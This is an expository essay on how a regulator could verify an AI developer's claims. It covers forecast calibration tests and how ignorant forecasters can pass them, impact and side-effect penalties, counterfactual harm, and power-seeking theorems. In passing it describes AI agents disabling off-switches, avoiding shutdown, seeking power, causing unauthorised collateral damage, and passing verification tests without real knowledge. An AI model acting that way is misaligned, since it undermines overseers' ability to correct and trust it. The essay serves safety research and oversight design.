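The Brier score does separate them. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 30 per cent scores 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, and the one who knows the weather scores 0. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and the average of ρ(p)(1 − ρ(p)) over all days, which is small when the forecasts separate mostly wet days from mostly dry ones. If wet and dry days alternate, someone who always says 50 per cent is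 perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 90 per cent before each wet day and 10 per cent before each dry one scores 0.01, despite being slightly miscalibrated.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects her best score if she states her actual credence. If her credence is q and she states p, she expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

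which is lowest when p = q. So the rule gives her a reason to be honest, but an honest forecaster may still know nothing. If rain has an independent chance of 0.3 every day, nobody can expect to do better than 0.21, and the forecaster who always says 30 per cent knows all there is to know. If rain is predictable, the same 0.21 shows that she is ignorant. The verifier would have to know in advance how predictable the weather is. Foster and Vohra make this objection to a test based on another proper rule, and conclude that such rules are good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one.

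### How to stay calibrated while knowing nothing

Dawid proved that anyone with coherent credences, however ignorant, must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run. But she can be wrong about this. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes 1985) showed that no prior is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. For any fixed method that turns the weather so far into a definite forecast x, it could rain with probability x + 0.5 when x is at most 0.5, and with probability 1 − x when x is higher. It would then rain on 80 per cent of the days for which she forecasts 30 per cent, and on 10 per cent of the days for which she forecasts 90 per cent. More simply, it could rain exactly when her forecast is below 50 per cent, and her calibration score would then never fall below 0.25.

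This construction depends on knowing what the forecaster will say. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can make her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as she likes, whatever the weather does and without knowing any meteorology. The weather may even depend on her past forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on today's random draw.

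The proof in their later survey treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather for a fixed number of days. The forecaster must choose each forecast from 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and she wants a low calibration score. Suppose first that the opponent has to announce his method, including the probabilities behind any random choices. Each day, the forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain from his method and the weather so far, and round it to the nearest allowed figure. If there are enough days, her expected score is at most 1/k.

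The minimax theorem of game theory applies to this game because one side's loss is the other's gain and each side has finitely many strategies. It implies that if she can keep her expected score that low whenever she knows the odds of his dice, she can also keep it that low without knowing anything about his dice, by rolling suitable dice of her own. So some randomised method works against every possible sequence of weather.

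A verifier can also check calibration on selected days. Suppose that two dry days are always followed by two wet ones, and the forecaster always says 50 per cent. She is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But the verifier can catch her by looking only at days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Foster and Vohra report that this doesn't help in general. For any list of such checks, even one containing every check a computer program could carry out, there is a randomised method that eventually passes them all on every sequence. A forecaster who uses such a method will always look right in hindsight, but her credences about the future need not merge with those of someone who knows the weather.

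### Why a better test doesn't solve the problem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem isn't limited to calibration. His result covers any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on a fixed number of days of forecasts and outcomes, provided that someone who forecasts with the true probabilities would pass with a probability of at least, say, 95 per cent, whatever process produces the weather. Sandroni proved that for any such test, a randomised method that uses no knowledge of the weather also passes with a probability of at least 95 per cent on every possible sequence of outcomes.

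An ignorant forecaster can pass a one-day test by saying that the chance of rain is 50 per cent. The test must pass that forecast whether or not it rains, because otherwise it would fail a truthful expert at least half the time whenever the true probability was 50 per cent. Over ten days, always saying 50 per cent is no longer safe, because the test can fail that forecast on as many as 51 of the 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days, including ten wet days in a row. But if ten wet days do happen, the test has to pass someone who was certain of them. By choosing at random among many theories about the weather, with the right odds, the ignorant forecaster will probably pass whatever the weather turns out to be.

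The general proof uses the same game as before, except that the forecaster now wants to pass the test. If the opponent announces how he will randomise, the ignorant forecaster can work out the probability of every sequence of weather. By forecasting those probabilities he becomes a truthful expert, whom the test has to pass. A version of the minimax theorem for infinitely many strategies then implies that, even without the announcement, he can randomise his forecasts so that he is likely to pass whatever the weather. The argument relies on the tester's commitment to pass every truthful expert, whatever the truth is. It also assumes that the forecaster knows the test, since the test determines who wins the game.

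Keeping the test secret protects a tester only if the forecaster can't guess the odds with which the tester will choose each test. A random choice among several fair tests is itself a fair test, so a forecaster who knows the odds can prepare for it. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) also considers a tester and a forecaster who choose at the same time. In its two-day example, the tests must pass a truthful expert with a probability of at least 3/8. An ignorant forecaster who correctly anticipates the tester can pass with a probability close to 3/8, even in the worst case, but a tester who correctly anticipates the forecaster can limit him to 2/8.

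### Ways out and what they cost

One way out is to let the test run forever. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, ask the forecaster to hand over a complete theory at the start, with a probability for everything that might happen. For each theory, their test picks out a set of sequences that is certain to contain the actual one if the theory is true, but has probability zero under most other theories. They showed that such a test can be built so that, however an ignorant forecaster randomises, there are uncountably many sequences on which he is sure to fail. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, managed without it. The complete theory is essential, though. Eran Shmaya proved that if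 a test uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes, an ignorant forecaster can pass it even on an endless record. (The theorem covers all Borel tests, which includes any test that anyone is likely to write down.)

Olszewski and Sandroni show that the ignorant forecaster fails on "many sequences" in the sense that those sequences form a topologically large set. But the coin-toss sequences in which the frequency of heads does not settle at one half are also a large set in that sense, and a fair coin has probability zero of producing one. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can pick any date in advance and very probably avoid failing any fair test until then. A regulator with a deadline therefore gains nothing from such a test, and its inventors say that they are "not confidently advocating" its use.

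Another approach is to make the cheating strategy too hard to compute. The test in Fortnow and Vohra (2006), *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, treats a string of zeros and ones as a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the list is correct and, after seeing the number, she gave that list a probability of less than, say, 5 per cent. A truthful expert rarely fails, because she fails only when something happens that had a chance of less than 5 per cent. But an ignorant forecaster who can pass on every string must give the correct factors of any number a probability of at least 5 per cent, so we could find them by drawing repeatedly from her forecasts. Nobody has published a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, and Fortnow and Vohra give another test that requires even harder computations to cheat. However, data on weather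 and passengers don't encode prime factors, and a quite simple program can still pass an ordinary calibration test.

Comparing rival forecasters is more practical. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30 per cent every day gives the actual sequence a probability of 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.002. A rival who gives each day's actual weather a probability of 90 per cent gives the sequence 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is about 157 times as much. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the probability her rival gives the sequence, divided by the probability she gives it, has an expected value of at most 1. The chance that this ratio reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, even if the rival randomises. Foster and Vohra describe a test of this kind, by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that identifies the informed expert to any desired precision within a fixed time. However,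 if neither forecaster knows the truth, both can independently produce forecasts that pass a test meant to pick out someone who does. This limits the method for AI systems, because the developer is often the only party with enough access to make an informed forecast.

A verifier can also restrict the theories that forecasters may propose. Suppose everyone knows that one of two theories is true, and that the data will almost certainly show which. An ignorant forecaster who picks one at random must pick at least one of them with a probability of no more than a half, so if that theory is true, he passes at most about half the time. Sandroni's argument fails here because the opponent's coin toss between the two theories produces a mixture that isn't a permitted theory, so the test doesn't have to pass someone who forecasts with it. If the permitted class includes all such mixtures (and is closed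 in a technical sense), the problem comes back. Olszewski and Sandroni show that this happens for exchangeable processes, so a verifier can't solve the problem just by requiring theories in which the order of the trials doesn't matter.

Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, instead require the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. For the kinds of theories statisticians ordinarily use, an informed expert passes this test and an ignorant one can't manipulate it. But with any such restriction, the verifier may fail someone who knows the truth if it lies outside the permitted class.

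A verifier cannot, in general, screen out ignorant forecasters by offering a contract that pays well for good forecasts and charges for bad ones. *Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007) proves that an ignorant forecaster will sign any contract that gives an informed expert a definite expected gain, whatever the true probability is. This holds even if the ignorant forecaster is extremely cautious and signs only if he expects to gain however things turn out.

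One of their contracts shows how someone who knows nothing about the weather can still expect to gain. Someone who gives a 49 per cent chance of rain receives 1.34 if it stays dry and pays 1.14 if it rains. Someone who says 50 per cent receives 1.35 if it rains and pays 1.15 if it stays dry. There are similar terms for every other figure, and an expert who states the true probability always expects to gain at least 0.1. A cautious person who knows nothing won't commit to a single figure, since he might lose. But if he tosses a coin to choose between 49 and 50 per cent, he can expect to gain about 0.105 if it rains and 0.095 if it stays dry.

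Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, reply that an expert is worth paying only if her knowledge would improve the decision, and that contracts can screen out ignorant forecasters if the possible probabilities are suitably restricted. Suppose we know that the chance of rain is either below 10 per cent or above 90. A contract could pay 1 for a correct prediction and charge 2 for a wrong one. An expert expects to gain at least 0.7, while someone who guesses by tossing a coin expects to lose 0.5. But the contract deters ignorant forecasters only if they are cautious enough, and an optimistic one might still sign.

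### A developer's stated probability of harm

Suppose the developer of the bus company's AI system states every morning the probability that the day's notices will cause more than ten complaints. After two years, its forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated on a test that the regulator published in advance. This record does not by itself show that the developer knows anything about the notices, because a randomising forecaster who had never read one could have done just as well. The developer may still be honest and well informed. The regulator would learn more from a bad record, because someone who knew the probabilities would very probably have passed.

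The regulator would learn more by asking for a single figure in advance. Suppose the developer claims that the notice about normal service misleads 2 per cent of the passengers who read it, and the regulator then tests 1,000 randomly chosen passengers. Random sampling justifies treating the results as independent trials with a fixed rate, and committing to one figure prevents the developer from hedging. If the claim is true, the regulator should find about 20 misled passengers, and will rarely find fewer than 10 or more than 30. A developer with no idea of the rate cannot choose a figure that will probably pass whatever the rate is, so passing is some evidence that the developer knew the rate.

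A low Brier score is not evidence that the developer knows which passengers are at risk. If the notice misleads 2 per cent of passengers, a developer who gives every passenger a 2 per cent probability of being misled scores 0.0196. That score is low only because the harm is rare, and a developer who gave every passenger a probability of zero would score 0.02. Both scores are possible even if the notice misleads half of the passengers who work nights, provided few enough passengers do.

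## Impact as a change in what agents can achieve

A regulator who tests a developer's stated probability of harm also needs a way to measure the size of each harm. The simplest proposal measures an action's impact by how far it moves the world from the state it would otherwise have been in, without reference to people.

To measure that distance, we have to describe the states, perhaps by the positions of all the particles or by a list of objects and their properties. Neither description reflects what people care about. The bus operator could repaint its whole fleet, changing the colour of thousands of square metres of metal, without affecting anyone's evening, but cancelling one bus would keep just a single vehicle in the depot and leave the nurse with no way home. In the illustrated essay *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters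 who are late but hardly at all to anyone else.

On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan compared a butterfly whose wingbeat changes all the weather on Earth a year later with someone who steers a hurricane into a major city. Both change the world a lot, but only steering the hurricane seems like something to prevent. His guest Victoria Krakovna, who worked on this problem at DeepMind, agreed that a measure of impact probably can't be useful if it ignores what people value.

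### Attainable utility

Turner's explanation is that something feels like a big deal when it changes how well we can get what we want. An agent's attainable utility is how well it could achieve a given goal from its present situation, and the impact of an event on the agent is the change in that number. If a reward function R represents the goal, the attainable utility of a state s is

V(s) = the highest expected value, over all plans, of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

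where s₀ is s, the later states are those the plan leads to, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that the nurse's only goal is to be home by midnight, and ignore discounting. If she has a 0.95 chance of managing it when the last bus runs and a 0.3 chance when she has to find a taxi, the cancellation lowers her attainable utility by 0.65.

Impact in this sense is always a comparison. Turner points out that if we had grown up expecting the sun to explode, news that it won't would be a big deal, but because we already expect it to survive, the same fact has no impact on us. In the discussion under a later essay, *Attainable Utility Theory*, he says that we feel impacted when our *beliefs* about how well we can get what we want change. That may be right about feelings, but a verifier should distinguish what people believe they can achieve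 from what they can achieve. If the nurse hasn't heard about the cancellation, she feels nothing, although her chance of getting home has already fallen. A false rumour of a cancellation would upset her without changing her chance of getting home.

The formula also measures attainable utility as if the agent planned perfectly. If a free staff minibus leaves from the back of the hospital, the best plan uses it, so the nurse's attainable utility hardly falls even if she has never heard of the minibus. To measure what she can achieve, we have to count only the plans she could find with what she knows.

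Some readers of *Attainable Utility Theory* objected that the definition leaves things out. A taxi driver who doesn't care where he goes has to change all his plans when a passenger names her destination, but his attainable utility stays the same. Another reader imagined a distant planet where joy and suffering exactly cancel out. Its destruction would feel like a big deal, even though by our own values nothing would be better or worse. Turner replied that both cases feel to him like learning a fact. People's feelings evidently differ here, so they can't settle the definition. But the planet example shows that attainable utility adds gains and losses into one number. If the operator cancels the nurse's bus and pays her exactly enough to make up for it, her total doesn't change, so a verifier who wants to know what she lost has to look at each of her goals separately.

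### Value impact and objective impact

Turner divides impact into value impact, which matters to agents with particular goals, and objective impact, which matters to agents in general. His examples involve imaginary robots called Pebblehoarders, who care only about collections of pebbles. Turning all the pebbles on their planet into obsidian blocks would be value impact, because the Pebblehoarders would lose everything they value while a human visitor would hardly mind. A meteor hitting the Earth would be objective impact, because it would be bad for humans and also for any Pebblehoarder there, who could no longer collect pebbles if it died.

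"Objective" here means general across goals. Objective impact still depends on goals, since an agent that rates every outcome equally would lose nothing to the meteor. It also depends on the agent's situation. A Pebblehoarder at home on its own planet wouldn't care about the meteor, and cash is useful for almost any goal, but only where people accept it. Objective impact is no more factual than value impact, since both are matters of fact once the parameters are fixed.

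One objection is that no test separates the two kinds of impact. A voucher for a single shop affects some goals and not others, and so does a late bus. Such cases seem too common for a defender to reply that natural events affect either very few goals or nearly all of them, and that we therefore rarely have to draw a line. A verifier can avoid drawing one by reporting how general an impact is. Suppose a city lists 200 goals that its residents pursue and counts how many become at least 10 per cent less attainable. A power cut might affect 190 of them, the cancelled bus 15 and the repainted fleet none. Critics could still dispute which goals belong on the list, because the loss of the last bus will look trivial if nearly all of them are daytime goals.

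### Two formal measures

The best-known formal measures of impact come from attempts to design a general penalty for side effects, so that a robot's designers don't have to list everything it shouldn't break. For example, they may reward the robot for crossing a room and forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in its way.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the robot a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the robot's attainable utility if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

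Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The robot then maximises its task reward minus λ × Penalty / Scale. The parameter λ sets how cautious the robot is. Scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so Penalty / Scale does not depend on the units.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 if it does nothing. If it shoves a box into a corner and can't get it out, they are worth 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The penalty is 0.5, all from the second goal. If we drop that goal from the set, the penalty is 0, although the robot has done the same thing to the box. Adding goals can also hide the damage. With 97 more goals that stay at 0.5, the penalty is still 0.5, but the scale it is divided by rises from 1.9 to 50.4, so the scaled penalty falls from about 0.26 to 0.01.

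Turner and colleagues draw the auxiliary goals at random, by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. In their version of the box task, five such goals were enough to keep the box out of the corner. They argue that this works because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, so a robot that preserves some of them tends to preserve others that nobody listed. A random draw also stops a developer from picking convenient goals, provided the developer can't keep redrawing until convenient ones come up. But the draw depends on what counts as a state. If the operator's simulator records the locations of buses but not passengers, no goal drawn from it will be about getting a passenger home.

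The other measure is relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The reachability of a state x from a state s is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x by the best route. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps away has a reachability of about 0.61, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If s is the current state and s′ is the baseline, the penalty is

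d(s, s′) = (1/n) × Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

where the sum runs over all n states. It is the average loss of reachability. A simpler penalty, which only asks whether the agent can get back to the baseline, treats one broken vase like a hundred. In Krakovna and colleagues' box task, the robot can't restore the starting position whichever way it pushes the box, so under the simpler penalty it has no reason to avoid the corner. Relative reachability is lower for the better push, because more states remain within reach.

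Relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues count gains as well, because a robot that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that people turn off, and a penalty only on losses would give it no reason to leave the switch alone. But a measure that counts gains also penalizes a robot for improvements, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can discourage desirable changes. They write both measures as special cases of one formula, a weighted sum of differences in value between the current state and a baseline, and suggest that people could supply the weights, since we care much more about some states than others.

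### What the action is compared with

Suppose the nurse had a 0.9 chance of getting home by midnight in January. In March the council closed a bridge, lowering her chance to 0.6. In April the AI system cancelled the last bus, lowering it to 0.2, and in May the system changed the lettering on its displays. Her loss is 0.7 compared with the starting state in January, 0.4 compared with what would have happened if the system had never acted (the inaction baseline), and 0 compared with what would have happened if the system had skipped only its latest action (the stepwise inaction baseline).

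With the starting state as the baseline, changes that others make, such as the council's bridge, count towards the agent's impact, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under both relative reachability and attainable utility, because eaten sushi is no longer available for anything else.

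The inaction baseline removes that problem but gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is intact, but it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The penalty for this difference continues until the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise baseline penalizes each action only once, so the agent gains nothing by breaking the vase. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when that action is compared with doing nothing. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized. Both groups of researchers handle this by projecting each option forward, assuming the agent does nothing further.

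*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that the projection isn't enough. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The measure penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, and the agent gets no credit for preventing it. With the bus system, a stepwise measure that counts gains would give a penalty of 0.4 for cancelling the bus and another 0.4 for restoring it, although the nurse ends up in the same position as before.

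Krakovna and colleagues preferred the stepwise baseline in 2018, but in 2020 they recommended running the baseline from the start. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna suggested using the task reward to handle the rescued vase. The reward should be given for the vase being intact, not for rescuing it. She had no answer for tasks whose good effects come later. An agent that finds a cure for cancer shouldn't offset the extra years people live, even though an agent that builds a power plant should clean up the pollution.

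"Doing nothing" also has no clear meaning outside a simulation. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so a robot driver that spills coffee over the seats has made nothing worse than that baseline. For the bus system, doing nothing might mean keeping last year's timetable, running no buses at all, or using a human scheduler. The 2020 paper takes the baseline as given and leaves the choice to later work.

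### Harm needs a default too

Counterfactual harm differs from impact, though people easily confuse the two. It compares how well off someone is with how well off she would otherwise have been, and leaves out what she could have achieved. If the nurse had already decided to sleep at the hospital, the cancellation reduced her options without harming her.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formula. Let y be the actual outcome, y\* an outcome that might have occurred under some default action, and U the affected person's utility. Then

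harm = Σ P(y\* under the default, given what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

where the sum runs over all the outcomes y\*. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under both, 80 per cent of patients survive. But the first never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. The second has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered.

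The default here is no treatment. If the default is instead the first treatment, and the second kills patients regardless of how they would have done on the first, the harm of the second rises to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice for judging negligence. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility, so an action can count as harmful if it causes the person's utility to fall below that level. The operator and the nurse might well disagree about how good an evening a passenger is entitled to expect, and so about where to set the default level.

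A verifier also can't calculate counterfactual harm from trial results alone. Survival rates of 50 per cent without treatment and 80 per cent with it are consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.2, depending on how many of the patients who die with treatment would have survived without it. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from assumptions about how the treatments work, so anyone who reports a harm figure has to publish the causal model behind it.

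### Whose abilities count

Turner's essays are about how events affect people, but the Qᵢ in the penalty are the robot's own attainable utilities. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues object that these methods account only for how the agent's actions will affect its own future abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that the futures these methods protect are the agent's own options.

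This fits the original aim of Turner and colleagues, who wanted a robot that could still do the right job after its designers had corrected its goal. Such a robot has to keep its own options open. Its abilities can also serve as a proxy for ours when we need the same things. For example, neither of us can use a broken vase. But the bus system's abilities are a poor proxy for the nurse's. After cancelling the last bus, the system can still run almost any timetable from tomorrow, so its penalty may be close to zero even though the nurse is stranded.

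Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent extra reward according to how much *other* agents can expect to achieve from the state it leaves the world in. The agent needs a list of value functions the others might have, with a probability for each. The designers must also choose how to combine these values. If the value for one of 100 equally weighted agents falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the rest stay at 0.9, the average falls by only 0.007, while the value for the worst-off agent falls by 0.7. In one version, the agent gets no credit for improving on the starting state, but it may still harm some people and offset this by benefiting others.

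This comes closer to what a regulator wants to know, but the verifier now needs evidence about what passengers want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid guessing people's actual goals by counting a wide range of possible goals, so their measure is of human power.

### Early tests and what followed

The first tests of these measures used gridworlds, which are simulations the size of a small board game. Turner and colleagues' agent had five actions and at most 20 moves. It behaved well in all five tasks when the measure counted absolute changes and used the stepwise baseline and forward projection. The starting-state version failed two tasks, and the inaction version and the version that counted only losses failed one each. These results are good evidence that the parameters matter, but weak evidence about larger systems. In the 2020 tests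 of future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues' exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An agent that used a small neural network to approximate the method still caused about one side effect per episode on that puzzle, compared with three for an agent without a penalty.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a more complicated game for testing side effects and said that measures of this kind needed further research before they could handle large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to this game with a single random auxiliary goal, and the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) found that important problems were still unsolved.

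The penalty has since reappeared in work on language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the penalty's form but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers. Other recent work tests for particular side effects without computing attainable utility. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents that finish a harmless task also delete unrelated files or weaken access controls, and *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether a model will pay to avoid killing animals.

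*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is the most useful of these for a verifier. It tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and any other change counted as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of those that achieved the user's goal. The second figure falls to 4.1 per cent without ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before acting. Newer models have replaced most of the 11, so the method matters more than the rates. A program replays the logged actions from the same starting state and checks them against the list of authorised changes, so a third party can reproduce every verdict.

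This reliability comes from checking whether an action was authorised instead of measuring its impact. An unauthorised comment on a ticket counts as collateral damage even if it hurts nobody. The operator has authorised the bus system to change the timetable, so the system could cancel every late bus in the city without causing collateral damage in this sense.

### What a developer would have to publish

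A verifier can recompute a claim such as "this cancellation had an impact of 0.4" only if the developer publishes all of the following.

| Item | Example for the bus system |
|---|---|
| Whose abilities count | Passengers who used the last bus in the past year |
| Their goals, with weights | Home by midnight, 0.7; home by one, 0.3 |
| What they know and can do | Have read the timetable; can call a taxi; cannot drive |
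| What counts as a state | Positions of buses and passengers, and the time |
| The model of what leads to what | Travel times and the chance of finding a taxi |
| The baseline | The timetable in force before the system took over |
| How far ahead to look, and the discount factor | One night, no discounting |
| How to combine the differences | Losses only, averaged over passengers, with the worst case alongside |
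| The log of the system's actions | Each change to the timetable, with the time |

If the goals are random, the developer also has to publish the rule for drawing them and the random seed, so that others can repeat the draw. If the developer estimated the attainable utilities by machine learning, it has to publish the code and settings too. Turner and colleagues did this for their gridworlds, and one of their examples shows how much a single setting can matter. An agent that wants to stay switched on has two moves in which to disable its off-switch. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. Doing nothing on the first move is still worth 249, because the agent can disable the switch on the second. So disabling it immediately gets a penalty of only 1 if we compare the two actions directly, but about 250 if we compare it with continuing to do nothing.

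With all of this, two verifiers should get the same number, but that number could still be wrong for the nurse if the model is wrong. If the operator's model gives stranded passengers a 0.6 chance of finding a taxi after midnight, the verifier can send people to the hospital stop on 50 randomly chosen nights and count how often they find one.

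## Power as the ability to reach many goals

Power is an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, whereas attainable utility measures how well it could achieve one particular goal. A monthly bus pass gives a nurse more power than a single ticket home, even if she only wants to go home tonight. Nobody can check a claim that an AI system has little power, or that it leaves passengers with plenty, without knowing which goals the claim covers.

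### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average attainable utility over many goals. They start from a probability distribution D over reward functions and define an agent's power in a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from D, V(s) is the utility the agent can attain from state s if its goal is R, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total over all future steps into an average per step.

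Their small example has eight states. An agent at a junction can enter a room on the left, a room on the right or a dead end that represents shutdown, and it can never return to the junction. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In the dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. The right-hand room has two corners, and an agent in the lower one can settle in whichever has the higher reward. The higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so the lower corner has a POWER of 2/3. The left-hand room also has two corners, but the agent can stay in only one of them and can visit the other at most every other step. The corner where it can stay has a POWER of about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

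This matches the intuition that shutdown leaves an agent with the least power. But Turner and colleagues point out that the ordering depends on D. If the agent wants only to be switched off, so that the dead end always has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, then the dead end has a POWER of 1 and the right-hand corner has 0, even though the rooms are the same.

### Counting rearranged goals

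Turner and colleagues respond by considering each distribution together with all its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. They count how many of these give one state more POWER than another, and how many do the reverse. For example, there are eight ways to give one state a reward of 1 and the rest 0. One gives the dead end more POWER than the right-hand corner, and two give the corner more. The other five give both the same POWER, because the agent can't reach the rewarded state from either place.

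They prove that this holds much more generally. Suppose we can relabel the states, by swapping some of them in pairs, so that every option the agent has in one state becomes an option it has in another. Then, whichever distribution we start from, consider all the distributions we can get by rearranging its rewards among the states. At least as many of them give more POWER to the state with more options as give more to the other state. If a distribution gives the dead end more POWER than the corner, swapping the rewards of those two states reverses the order, because the corner now offers at least what the dead end offered before, and the dead end offers no more than the corner did. Different distributions remain different after the swap, so at least as many distributions give the corner more POWER as give the dead end more.

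This gives a verifier something to check without choosing a distribution of goals, since anyone who accepts the same map of the rooms will get the same result. Turner and colleagues prove similar results about behaviour. In many environments where shutdown is a dead end, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

However, "most" here means only that at least half of the members that don't rank the two states equally agree, and it applies to one pair of states at a time. Most members may rank the dead end below the left-hand room, and most may rank the left-hand room below the right-hand one, without most holding both rankings. The proofs also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and options that match exactly after relabelling, which irregular randomness in the environment can prevent.

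More POWER doesn't always make an action the best choice either. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a route with a POWER of 3/4 and one with a POWER of 2/3. For two-thirds of the random goals, the optimal agent takes the route with less POWER because the other is a detour. The detour keeps an extra option open, which is worth a lot on average, but most agents in this example don't need it.

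Like attainable utility, POWER assumes perfect planning, so anyone who could buy the winning lottery ticket counts as having the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where a similar problem arises. One room leads to two final states, and half of the available actions lead to each. Another room leads to three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, out of more actions than anyone could try. With uniformly random rewards and no discounting, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the first room and 3/4 in the second. An agent that can't find those two actions has 2/3 in the first room and 1/2 in the second.

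They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the plan the agent would actually make for each goal. This is more realistic, but a verifier now also needs to know how well the agent plans. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results about behaviour beyond optimal agents to any decision procedure that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its settings. It also shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

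### Why "most goals" may not include the ones we meet

Each goal counts equally, but some are more likely than others to end up in a real system. AI designers also usually try to specify good reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points but suspect that it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we learn little about what an agent will do by counting the ways its values could be rearranged among outcomes. He imagines meeting an old lady and valuing the outcomes in which he helps, robs, blackmails or murders her at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime is his best option in 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange those values. But he never had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

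The same is true of an AI system if its training reliably connects rewards to the right outcomes. So the theorem gives a reasonable expectation only when we know nothing about how an agent's goals relate to its options. It doesn't rule out a developer's claim that its system won't seek power, but the developer has to show what in the training makes the system's goals differ from a random shuffle of rewards among outcomes.

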